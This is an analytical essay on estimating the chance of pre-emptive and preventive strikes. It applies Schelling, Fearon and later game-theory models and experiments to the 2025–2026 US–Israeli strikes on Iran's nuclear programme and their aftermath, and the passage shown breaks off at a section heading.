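The first estimates of the damage ranged from months to many years. On 25 June 2025 the Associated Press reported an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back only a few months (Price, Jalonick et al., 2025). Trump rejected the assessment and said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects several other official estimates. The most useful later figures come from a May 2026 Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco, based on sources familiar with American intelligence, and from further details of that report in Middle East Eye (2026).

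| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | a few months | delay to the programme | Price and colleagues |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "many years" | delay to a weapon | Arms Control Association |
| Late June 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | "years" | rebuilding the three bombed sites | Arms Control Association |
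| 29 June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | "matter of months" | restarting some enrichment | Arms Control Association |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | one to two years | delay to a weapon | Arms Control Association |
| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | 9–12 months to a bomb, up from 3–6 before June 2025 | time needed if Iran decided to build | Middle East Eye |

Grossi's and Gabbard's estimates could both have been right, because Iran could restart a few centrifuges within months and still need years to rebuild Natanz. The Pentagon and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed more directly. The Pentagon's spokesman said that the delay was "closer to two years" (Flaherty and Luna, 2025, *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says*).

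The figures from May 2026 deserve the most weight, because the agencies had had ten months to study the damage. Subtracting 3–6 months from 9–12 gives a setback of three to nine months, with six in the middle. That is much closer to the early leak than to the politicians' claims. The agencies also found that two months of war in 2026 had not changed the time Iran would need. American and Israeli attacks had concentrated on conventional targets, although Israel hit several important nuclear sites.

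Israel and the United States had also disagreed about how quickly Iran could build a nuclear weapon. Before the 2025 strikes, American analysts thought that Iran would need one or two weeks to make enough bomb-grade uranium and at least three months more to build a weapon that a missile could carry. Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, thought that Iran could make a crude device in 15 days. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes the gap to these different definitions of a weapon. A government that fears a crude device will see an emergency when its ally expects a few months' warning, even if they agree about Iran's centrifuges.

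In the ten-year example, where the target has a 40 per cent chance of building a bomb if nobody attacks, a strike that sets it back six months leaves the attacker worse off if it raises that chance by more than about two percentage points. The break-even chance is 42 per cent, which is the 3.6 armed years expected without a strike divided by the 8.5 that would follow if the target built a bomb after the strike. With the Pentagon's figure of a two-year setback, the strike could raise the chance by more before the attacker ended up worse off. With a six-month setback, an attacker can be sure of gaining only if it thinks the target was at least 94 per cent likely to build a bomb without a strike.

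In March 2025 American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. But Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs. It may have wanted to keep the option of building a bomb quickly.

It is uncertain whether the attacks have hardened Iran's resolve. They removed Khamenei, who had kept the weapons programme suspended. In March 2026 Reuters found hardliners calling for a bomb and for Iran to reconsider its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) argued in September that Iran's case for a weapon might be growing. But Iran had agreed in June 2026 to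 dilute its highly enriched uranium, though the memorandum collapsed before anyone could test the promise. The talk of a bomb is worrying, but construction would be stronger evidence that Iran's resolve has hardened.

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the facilities damaged in either year's attacks. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) notes that Gabbard had told Congress much the same about enrichment earlier in the year. In February the Alma Research and Education Center, an Israeli institute, had reported that reconstruction was under way, citing the clearing of debris among other evidence. Satellite pictures from January did show work at Natanz and Isfahan, but some experts thought that the Iranians were only checking what had survived.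 Grossi's statement is the better guide because it is later and broader, so Iran's rivals should not assume that the country is racing to rebuild.

His statement covered only what his agency could observe, and in November it still had not inspected any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* (2026). He also could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which by the IAEA's yardstick would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In early 2026 the agency reported that much of the uranium was buried at Isfahan. As long as nobody can check, optimists in Washington can reasonably assume that the stockpile is still buried, while pessimists in Jerusalem can reasonably assume that it is missing.

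The other limit is that he was talking about damaged facilities. The most disputed site in Iran has never been hit.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain is a tunnel complex in granite, about two kilometres south of Natanz. Iran announced it in 2020 as a centrifuge assembly plant, after suspected Israeli sabotage of a workshop above ground. Israeli intelligence reportedly believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there in autumn 2025. On 22 July 2026, Iran's foreign ministry denied any nuclear activity at the site and called the American threats an invented pretext (Infostart, *Donald Trump ijesztőt nyilatkozott az iráni háború kapcsán*, 2026). Iran has not let inspectors into the site.

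Analysts of satellite images disagree about whether construction sped up in 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, saw late-stage construction with no acceleration, and no sign that Iran could quickly replace what it had lost. CSIS thought the pace had increased. The evidence for 2026 is clearer. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), published in September, found more road traffic at the site than in any earlier year, along with newly hardened entrances. The work continued under the June memorandum, in which Iran had promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was.

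CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim about centrifuges. Its analysts doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, because the vehicles they saw were for construction and Iran had not tightened security inside the perimeter. A day later, Grossi said that inspectors had seen movement around the complex but did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). The photographs taken so far are consistent with either stored centrifuges or an empty hall.

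The tunnels would be hard to destroy. The heaviest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, reportedly penetrates about 60 metres of ground, and some estimates put the halls 80 to 100 metres down. Those estimates are based on the volume of rock that Iran has removed, but nobody can tell from that volume whether the tunnels run down or sideways. Fordow was also at least 80 metres deep, but it had a ventilation shaft. The Americans dropped 12 of the bombs above the shaft in pairs, the second into the crater of the first, so that the blast travelled down it. Iran has had a year to design the tunnels without that weakness, and the United States has few of the bombs left. CSIS thinks that the Pentagon might instead collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan, which would delay Iran until it dug them out.

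Between 21 July and 26 November, Trump publicly threatened the site at least four times and did not hit it. Adding the conventional half a case to both the strikes and the non-strikes gives an estimated chance of a strike of 0.5 / 5, or 10 per cent, per threat. A fifth threat by itself should therefore not alarm an analyst much.

His stated beliefs matter more. On 28 July he said he knew exactly what was going on at the mountain. On 26 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*, he said he would "absolutely" hit it but that "we haven't seen any real activity there". CSIS had counted plenty of trucks, so by "activity" he presumably meant nuclear work. If he thinks none is happening, he has little reason to attack the site now, but one convincing intelligence report about centrifuges could change that within days.

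### What Iran did in return

In June 2025 Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, but it did little harm to the United States. On 23 June, the day after the American strikes, it gave warning and then fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The missiles killed nobody, and Trump thanked Iran for the warning. A ceasefire followed within a day.

An American planner who took that as a guide in February 2026 would have badly underestimated the consequences. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at six Arab states: Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. By 1 March Iranian fire had killed three American service members and seriously wounded five, and by 9 March the number killed had risen to six, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio warns US will no longer tolerate ‘hostage diplomacy’* (2026). Hezbollah,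 the Lebanese militia allied with Iran, attacked Israel, which responded by invading southern Lebanon. On 17 May drones hit the Barakah nuclear power plant in the Emirates, and Grossi told the UN Security Council that the region had narrowly escaped a nuclear disaster. The war has killed at least 8,000 people.

Iran retaliated most effectively by attacking shipping. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. The British navy's reporting centre counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and the shipping analysts Kpler counted 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait by the 27th. The energy consultancy Rystad estimated that oil flows from the region had almost recovered by October, then fell by about a fifth in the first half of November (cited in *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*). In early December oil still cost over 30 per cent more than it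 had in February.

Iran's responses in the two years probably differed largely because of what it thought its attackers wanted. In 2025 the Americans hit three nuclear sites and stopped, and Iran could end the exchange without losing face by firing a salvo it had warned of in advance. In 2026 the attack began with the killing of the supreme leader, and Trump urged Iranians to overthrow their government, so Iran's leaders had little reason to hold back if they expected to lose everything.

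The larger attack on Iran raised F, the attacker's loss from striking first, whereas in the earlier example a more destructive strike always lowered it. The attack gave Iran a reason to use its cheap, scattered drones, mines and missiles, and its reply relied heavily on them. Tehran's analyst should ask whether her rivals have learned this. In December Trump said that the blockade is enough and that he needs neither a deal nor more bombing, which suggests that he may have.

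The losses from the blockade also lower Iran's strike threshold in Ellsberg's formula. Iran's currency fell to a record low of more than 3 million rials to the dollar in late November. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said on 5 December that Iran would have no oil income left after the end of the month. He may be exaggerating, since Iran was still getting some oil past the blockade. But if he is even roughly right, Washington should raise its estimate of the chance that Iran will attack first.

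### Three hours before launch

On 11 June 2026 American forces had orders to bomb Iran that night, in a repeat of the previous night's strikes on radars, communications and air defences. The Navy had changed its flying schedule and crews had prepared the munitions. Trump then announced that Iran had agreed to the final points of a deal and that he had cancelled the attack. Two officials told NBC that the strikes had been three hours away (Eichner, 2026, *US military was 3 hours from Iran strike*).

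Anyone in Tehran who could see the preparations would have correctly read them as evidence that an attack that night was almost certain, but Trump cancelled it after the negotiations changed. Even Israeli officials were surprised, and one doubted that Iran's new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, had formally approved anything. The cancellation also surprised the US military more than Trump's threats had. Those public threats were no better a guide to what he would do than the preparations were. He had been talking about seizing Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, which was not on the target list.

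In June 2019 Trump said that he had stopped an earlier strike on Iran ten minutes before it was due, after Iran shot down an American drone. Besides these two cancellations, he went ahead at least four times: in June 2025, in February 2026, on 10 June 2026 and in July 2026. Six cases are far too few to give a rate, and cases of both kinds may be missing. Still, the two cancellations are a good reason not to put the chance of a strike above about 90 per cent on the basis of military preparations alone, even very late ones.

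The danger continued after the cancellation, and US forces were bombing Iran again within four weeks. A forecast for the night of 11 June therefore needed a very different probability from one for the whole summer.

Netanyahu's reported "step away" in December, if it happened, fits the same pattern. The decision seems to have depended on American support, so the analyst should estimate the chance of an attack with and without that support. Suppose she gives a 30 per cent chance that Washington will back an Israeli attack on the nuclear sites before 1 March 2027. She thinks the probability that Israel attacks is 70 per cent with backing and 10 per cent without it. Her estimate for an Israeli attack is then 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 10 = 28 per cent, and she should add something for an American strike without Israel. Clear news from Washington would move the 28 per cent to 70 or 10, a much bigger change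 than most of what she could learn by watching Israeli airfields would justify.

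## When each side fears the other will strike first

The analyst in Tehran was trying to discover Israeli and American plans, but some of what she had to predict was a reaction to her own government. Rubio's pre-emptive reason for war, for instance, rested on a forecast of what Iran would do. When two governments watch each other like this, an estimator has to work out both sides' chances of striking together. The rival's chance of striking depends on how likely it thinks an attack from her side is, and that depends partly on how frightened it believes her side to be. In the example of the 20 nuclear weapons, she guessed the rival's level of fear. She can improve on that guess by considering what her own government does, since that causes some of the fear.

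### Schelling's burglar

Schelling asked in 1958 whether mutual fear works as a "multiplier", so that a small initial chance of attack grows as each side comes to fear the other's fear, even if both reason perfectly well. His paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

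It is tempting to add these fears up. Let P1 be the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, P2 the chance that he thinks the householder wants to, P3 the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he wants to, and so on. The total chance that he shoots would then be

1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)(1 − P3)...

If every term in the series were 2 per cent, ten terms would give an 18 per cent chance of shooting, and an infinite series would make shooting certain. Schelling rejected this approach because no rule generates the later terms. Each is a new guess, and a person runs out of time or stamina after a few.

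Schelling therefore gave each player one unexplained number, P, the chance that the player attacks although it should not. The cause might be irrationality, a mishap, or a mistake by everyone else about what the player wants. Both players know both numbers. Peace is worth 1 to each player. A player who attacks by surprise gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Schelling assumed that two players who can both see that peace is their best outcome will choose it, apart from the chance P of a lapse.

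If P is 0.2 on each side and both choose to wait, the chance of peace is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. The expected gain from attacking by accident and the expected loss from suffering an accidental attack cancel out, so waiting is worth 0.64. Attacking an opponent who has chosen to wait is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both players therefore wait, and each one's chance of attacking stays at 20 per cent. If P is 0.8 on each side, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack for certain.

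The change comes at a P of 0.5. More generally, it comes at 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. This limit is a version of the strike threshold q*. Fear adds nothing to the original probabilities below the limit and makes war certain above it. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn, and he concluded that the higher layers of suspicion are superfluous among players like these. If the original probabilities do not justify shooting, both players know it, and neither has reason to worry that the other is worried.

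War is certain even if only one player is over the limit. If the steadier player has a P of 0.2 and the other's P is just under 0.5, the game is worth 0.25 to the steadier player and 0.55 to the erratic one. Once the erratic player's P passes 0.5, the steadier player has to attack in self-defence. The erratic one knows this and attacks too, so both get 0. A slight worsening in one government's reputation can therefore turn a modest risk into a war.

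If the erratic player's P is 0.6, the steadier player attacks only because it has some chance of catching the other by surprise. If it could not achieve surprise, it would do better to wait, and both players would be better off. Schelling therefore recommended that a government in this position visibly reduce its own ability to surprise the other side, or even pay to improve its enemy's alert system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

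### How careful governments can still frighten each other

The multiplier does appear if fear changes how likely a player is to attack, rather than only switching the player's choice from waiting to attacking. In the simplest case, both players are nervous. The householder sees the burglar's hand shake, becomes more likely to fire, and starts shaking too, which frightens the burglar further.

A government can become more likely to attack as the danger appears to grow, even if none of its members is nervous. Schelling's example is a group that decides by vote, whose members would need different levels of danger before they voted to attack. As the apparent danger rises, more members favour an attack, so a majority becomes more likely. Chance also plays a part, since some members may be absent on the day.

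The example closest to military practice is a warning system that makes mistakes. It can mistake a bomber for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given budget a rule that reduces one error increases the other. A strict rule might catch 80 per cent of real attacks and set off a mistaken "retaliation" 1 per cent of the time when there is no attack, while a loose rule might catch 95 per cent and err 4 per cent of the time. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the loose rule is better once the chance of an attack passes one in six. A government that comes to see the chance as 20 per cent would be right to loosen its rule, but this makes its own accidental attack four times as likely, which gives its rival reason to loosen its rule as well.

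In Schelling's model this process may settle down or run away, depending on the numbers. Even when it settles, both sides are worse off than if they had kept stricter rules. If both were equally likely to attack on purpose and had to have identical systems, they would do best with no warning system. But an agreement to be stricter is hard to enforce because the rule is in people's heads. Washington could not have inspected the judgement that Stanislav Petrov made in September 1983, for example. Schelling thought it more practical to improve both sides' equipment, with the richer side perhaps paying for the poorer side's, or to build forces that are bad at surprise attack.

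### A simple illustration of the feedback

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, two governments face each other for a year. Each has a 2 per cent chance of striking regardless of what it expects the other to do. Otherwise, it strikes only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above a certain threshold. Neither knows the other's threshold, but both know it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1/m. A larger m means that governments strike more readily out of fear.

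If the chance of being attacked is p, the chance that a government's threshold lies below p is m × p. The two sides are alike, so each strikes with the same probability p that it fears from the other:

p = 0.02 + 0.98 × m × p

With m at 0.5, p is 0.02 / 0.51, or about 4 per cent. With m at 0.9, it is about 17 per cent, which it approaches in steps. Each side begins by seeing a 2 per cent chance that the other will strike, and this fear raises its own chance of striking to 3.8 per cent. The other side's fear of that higher chance raises the figure to 5.3 per cent, then 6.7, with each increase smaller than the last. With m at 1.1, the increases grow instead, and after about twenty rounds the fear is above every possible threshold and both sides strike.

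A government with a threshold above 1 would not strike first even if it were certain of being attacked. The share of such governments is 1 − m, so the feedback stops when m is below 1.

| m | Share that would never strike out of fear | p if each side has a 2% chance of striking for its own reasons | p if that chance is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17% | 24% |
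| 0.95 | 5% | 29% | 38% |
| 1.1 | none | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows that making both sides one percentage point more reckless raises the risk by about two points when m is 0.5 and by nearly seven when m is 0.9. The same bad news should therefore raise the estimate much more when both forces are vulnerable.

Even if an estimator knows that her own leaders would never strike, the rival may still fear that they will. Suppose m is 0.9 and the rival assumes that her leaders are much like its own. It will put their chance of attacking at 17 per cent, and its own chance of striking will be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.17, which is also 17 per cent. She would therefore be wrong to answer 2 per cent on the grounds that the rival has nothing to fear.

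The result depends on how the thresholds are spread. Some governments in the illustration would strike at the slightest fear, which is probably unrealistic. If all thresholds lay between 0.3 and 0.7 instead, a 2 per cent fear would provoke nobody and p would stay at 2 per cent. But if something such as a false alarm made each side put the other's chance of striking above about 49 per cent, their fears would grow until both struck. Below that level, the fears would subside. The 2 per cent estimate is therefore fair in normal times but poor when such an alarm occurs.

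### What a little uncertainty does

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) show in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* that when peace and war can each be self-fulfilling in this way, a small disagreement between the two sides about how good peace is can be enough to determine which occurs.

In their model, two groups each choose between peace and attack in every period. Lasting peace is worth V, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth F, fighting when both attack is worth W, and being attacked while peaceful is worth S. (F is a payoff here but was a cost in Ellsberg's formula.) Attacking first is better than a simultaneous fight, which is better than being attacked while peaceful, so F > W > S. If both groups know V exactly, peace can last as long as V is at least F. The value of S makes no difference, because neither group expects to be attacked.

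Now let each group see V with a small private error. A group whose reading puts it on the border between peace and attack cannot tell whether the other's reading came out slightly higher or slightly lower, so it has to treat an attack as about a 50 per cent chance. For two equal groups, peace then survives only if

V − F > W − S

The left side of the condition is what a group loses by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the right side is what it saves by attacking an aggressive one. The condition still applies as the errors shrink toward zero. It is equivalent to a strike threshold above one half. In Schelling's game, where h is the worth of a surprise attack, this means h must be below 0.5. If h is 0.6, Schelling's players keep the peace as long as each one's P is below 0.4, but groups that see the value of peace slightly differently go to war.

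If both sides have full knowledge, more weapons on both sides always make peace safer, because they make war worse for the attacker. If each side's information contains private errors, peace also depends on how bad it is to be caught by an attack. More weapons make that worse too, and this effect can be the larger one. As an invented example, suppose peace is worth 10. When weapons are few, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 7, fighting when both sides attack is worth 5, and being caught is worth 3. Attacking a peaceful neighbour then loses 3 and attacking an aggressive one saves 2, so peace holds because the loss is larger. Automatic rifles lower the three values to 6, 3 and −2. The loss is now 4 and the saving 5, so peace fails. Nuclear weapons lower the values to −20, −24 and −26. The loss is then 30 and the saving only 2, so peace holds again. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest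 that this may be why nuclear weapons helped to keep the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

The same reasoning suggests that an unequal balance may be safer than an equal one, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side would gain little by striking first. But the weaker side has to keep enough weapons to inflict heavy losses on an unprovoked attacker. A credible promise of outside help, even if it would arrive late, may also reduce both sides' fear by making it less disastrous to be struck first.

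Taken literally, the model implies that any two evenly matched rivals with thresholds below 50 per cent will attack each other at once, but real rivals with vulnerable forces have gone years without doing so. The groups in the model decide at the same moment on private information, whereas governments can usually talk, watch each other and put off the decision. The model is therefore a poor source of probabilities, but it is useful because it gives as much weight to what a rival would lose by being struck first as to what it would gain by attacking. An estimator who looks only at the gain can easily neglect that loss.

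### When a threat calms the rival down

In the illustration, each side becomes more dangerous as the other does, but some rivals react in the opposite way. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, call aggressive acts strategic complements if one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other back off. Fear causes aggression when the acts are complements, and a lack of fear causes it when they are substitutes.

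Their model has two players who each hold part of a disputed territory. Each can leave things alone or push its troops over the line. If only one pushes, the other can give way or fight. If both push, they fight. When a fight would do great harm, a player who expects the other to push would rather give way, so aggression deters. When a fight would do little harm and moving first makes victory much more likely, giving way is the greater danger, so aggression provokes aggression. That result depends on each player disliking a loss of land more than it would like an equal gain.

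When the losses from fighting would be low, increasing them makes conflict more likely, because each side expects the other to concede more and is tempted to challenge it. A further increase makes challenges rarer only when the losses would already be very high. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who helped the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently because he was convinced that the United States would back down rather than risk a major war.

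Baliga and Sjöström warn in a footnote that the high cost of nuclear war puts rivals in the deterring kind of conflict only if a cautious player can always give way. The victim of a surprise attack cannot, so a high cost and a large advantage from going first could together produce the frightened kind. One crisis may contain both kinds. A state may push in a dispute over a city because it expects the other side to yield, while its generals fear losing their bombers on the ground. An alert by the other side might discourage the push but also alarm the generals.

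Outsiders can also start or prevent a war, according to Baliga and Sjöström's 2017 draft of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, which summarises their earlier work. In the frightened kind of conflict, extremists can start a war by sending messages that feed each side's fear, and direct talks between the two sides may restore trust. In the deterring kind, extremists cannot do this, but pacifists can prevent a war by persuading one side to back down. Schelling had already noted the danger that a third party could stage an ambiguous attack and let each side blame the other. An estimator who has decided that her rival is frightened should therefore pay more attention to provocations by militias and allies that the rival may think her government ordered.

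### What people do in the laboratory

In 2013 the psychologists Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi turned the burglar problem into a game for money. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes the design. Two strangers at separate computers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds in which they could press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and could not strike back. If nobody pressed, both kept everything. Pressing could benefit a player only by preventing an attack.

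Almost half of the players pressed. In a second version, where only one of the two could press and so had nothing to fear, one person out of 26 did. This is good evidence that fear, not spite, caused most of the attacks. Simunovic concludes in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these experiments, that for many people the presence of someone able to do harm is enough to prompt an attack. Players attacked members of another group about as often (32 per cent) as members of their own (29 per cent), but the groups were arbitrary and had no history of conflict.

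If one in 26 people attack for their own reasons and half attack once fear is added, then m in the illustration would be about 0.96. This assumes the players correctly guessed how many others would attack, though nobody had told them. It also rests on a single button press, so it isn't suitable for use in other estimates.

The payoffs of such games can also give a strike threshold. If both players press, each has an even chance of being first, so the expected payoff is halfway between the attacker's and the victim's. On that basis, attacking in the 2013 game was the better choice for anyone who put the chance of being attacked above 18 per cent. Almost half of the players attacked, so those who attacked out of fear were right to do so, although everyone would have earned more if nobody had pressed.

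Later experiments changed the stakes. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) used smaller sums and also set individuals against groups of three. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi repeated the original experiment with 176 students and a milder penalty. Chipman's *The Value of Hope* (2017) reports that the psychologist Nir Halevy ran the game in dollars.

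| Experiment | Each gets if nobody attacks | Attacker gets | Victim gets | Strike threshold | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and others, 2013 | 1,500 yen | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 yen | 400 | 100 | 40% | about 40% |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 1,000 yen | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
| Halevy, neutral condition | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

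Attack rates in the table do not consistently fall as the threshold rises, though they should. Two games with a threshold of 33 per cent produced attack rates of 19 and 50 per cent. The experiments differ in country, instructions and participants, and these differences seem to matter as much as the payoffs. In the game with the 19 per cent rate, players who attacked out of fear were mistaken, because too few others attacked to justify it. Attacking earned about 861 yen on average, against 904 for waiting.

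Groups of three had five minutes to talk before deciding. When they faced another group, they attacked about as often as individuals did, so discussion did not make people calmer. They attacked lone opponents about twice as often as they attacked other groups, though individuals who faced a group were no more aggressive than usual. Mifune and colleagues suggest that a group had more to lose in total, or that it wrongly expected a lone opponent to be frightened enough to attack. The second explanation would be a case of the fear of fear that Schelling thought superfluous for rational players, but the researchers did not test which explanation was right.

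Halevy put players into different moods before the game and found that only hope made a clear difference to how often they attacked. The attack rate was 31 per cent among hopeful players, compared with 49 per cent among the fearful, 51 per cent among the happy and 50 per cent in the neutral group. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because a passing mood is different from knowing that one's partner has a button. If the result holds outside the laboratory, giving a rival a reason for hope, such as a date for talks, may reduce the risk even when the threat remains.

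Longer games come somewhat closer to an arms race. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all its earnings and most of what it would have earned later, and it can no longer strike. Across four versions of the game, the study found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it, and mutual trust could greatly reduce the hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that in some conditions fear led up to 80 per cent of players to strike.

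Their own version lets players buy "rockets" over 12 rounds at one Australian dollar each. A player with more rockets can deactivate the other for A$1.50 without taking damage. If the numbers are equal, a strike deactivates both. Strikes became much more common when one player began half a rocket ahead, and much less common when players could not see each other's rockets, although they bought about as many. The rise under inequality probably does not refute Chassang and Padro i Miquel, because they required the weaker side to keep enough force to hurt an attacker, and in this game a player with fewer rockets can do no harm.

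These experiments cannot be used to estimate the probability that a government will strike first. The players are students who play anonymously for a few dollars, and they cannot telephone each other, lose an election or kill anyone. In most of the games the first strike always works and nobody retaliates, which makes attacking far more attractive than it would be to a general staff. The losses are also tiny compared with those of a real surprise attack, and the higher stakes could make leaders either more frightened or more careful. Halevy thinks his results apply better to personal relationships than to governments and armed forces, where institutions and standard procedures may outweigh moods. Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars among 67, which suggests that institutions usually do.

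The experiments do show that people who gain nothing by attacking, and know their opponent gains nothing either, will often attack anyway if the opponent can attack them. An estimator should therefore not dismiss the chance of a pre-emptive strike merely because neither government wants a war.

### Asking what the rival expects

Here the estimator mainly needs to judge what the rival thinks her government will do. She can do this by writing the estimate the rival would make of her government, using only what the rival can see. That excludes her government's intentions but includes its allies' actions and any exercises her colleagues regard as routine. Officials in Washington who knew that no attack was coming could easily underrate the fear behind RYaN, the Soviet programme that searched in the 1980s for signs of an American first strike.

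She then compares the result with the rival's threshold. If she thinks the rival puts the chance of an attack at about 10 per cent and would strike at 60, even a badly timed exercise is unlikely to matter. If she thinks the rival puts it at 25 per cent and would strike at 30, the exercise may be the most dangerous scheduled event. She should keep a range for both numbers, because the rival's leaders may disagree and she may be wrong about all of them.

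Before advising on an alert, an analyst also needs to judge whether the rival is frightened or opportunistic, testing how much it can get away with. Suppose she thinks an alert would raise a frightened rival's chance of striking from 5 to 9 per cent and lower an opportunistic rival's from 20 to 8. If she is 70 per cent sure that the rival is frightened, the risk is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 per cent without the alert and 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.7 per cent with it, so the alert lowers the risk slightly. At 75 per cent the two risks are equal, and above that the alert raises the risk.

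She may be able to avoid the choice. For instance, sending submarines to sea without moving bombers forward makes her government's forces harder to destroy while adding less to the rival's fear of a surprise attack. Telling the rival beforehand reduces secrecy somewhat, but it gives the rival's analysts more to base their estimate on than the submarines' departure.

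## Closing windows and races to finish first

Predicting a preventive strike requires knowing how fast the balance of power is shifting and whether the side gaining power can be trusted to keep a bargain afterwards. Mutual fear of a surprise attack does not explain these strikes.

The fear of being too late can also make a government rush its own project without attacking anyone. Economists call this "preemption" too, by which they mean finishing first. Rushing to finish is connected to rushing to strike, because a state that finishes sooner leaves its rival less time to strike.

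### Why a declining state may refuse a deal

War is costly, so there should be some division of the disputed thing that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

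Suppose two states share something worth 1 unit a year for ever, such as the income from a trade route. Each values a unit received next year at 0.9 of a unit received this year, so the whole stream is worth 10 units today. If they went to war, the winner would take all the income permanently, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 40 per cent chance from next year on.

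Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will demand more next year, up to the point where the declining state would rather fight. Fighting then would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so that is all the declining state will get from next year on. The rising state can offer at most the whole unit this year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the declining state attacks. If its chance of winning were to fall only to 55 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, and it would keep the peace.

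For the general condition, let p1 and p2 be the declining side's chances of winning now and later, δ the weight on next year, and c the cost of war in units of one year's stake. The declining side attacks if

p1/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ × (p2/(1 − δ) − c)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)(1 + c(1 − δ))

Fearon writes the same condition in terms of the rising state's chances. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.11. The left-hand side is 0.24 if the declining state's chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, and 0.105 if it falls to 55. The declining state does better by fighting now if its chance will drop below about 54 per cent.

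Any permanent split that gave the declining state between 50 and 70 per cent of the income would be better than war for both sides. But the rising state could push that share down to 30 per cent next year, and both governments know this. In Fearon's account the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", not a later attack. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling most of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over it. An estimator who asks only whether her rival fears an attack could miss this motive.

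### What the condition tells an estimator

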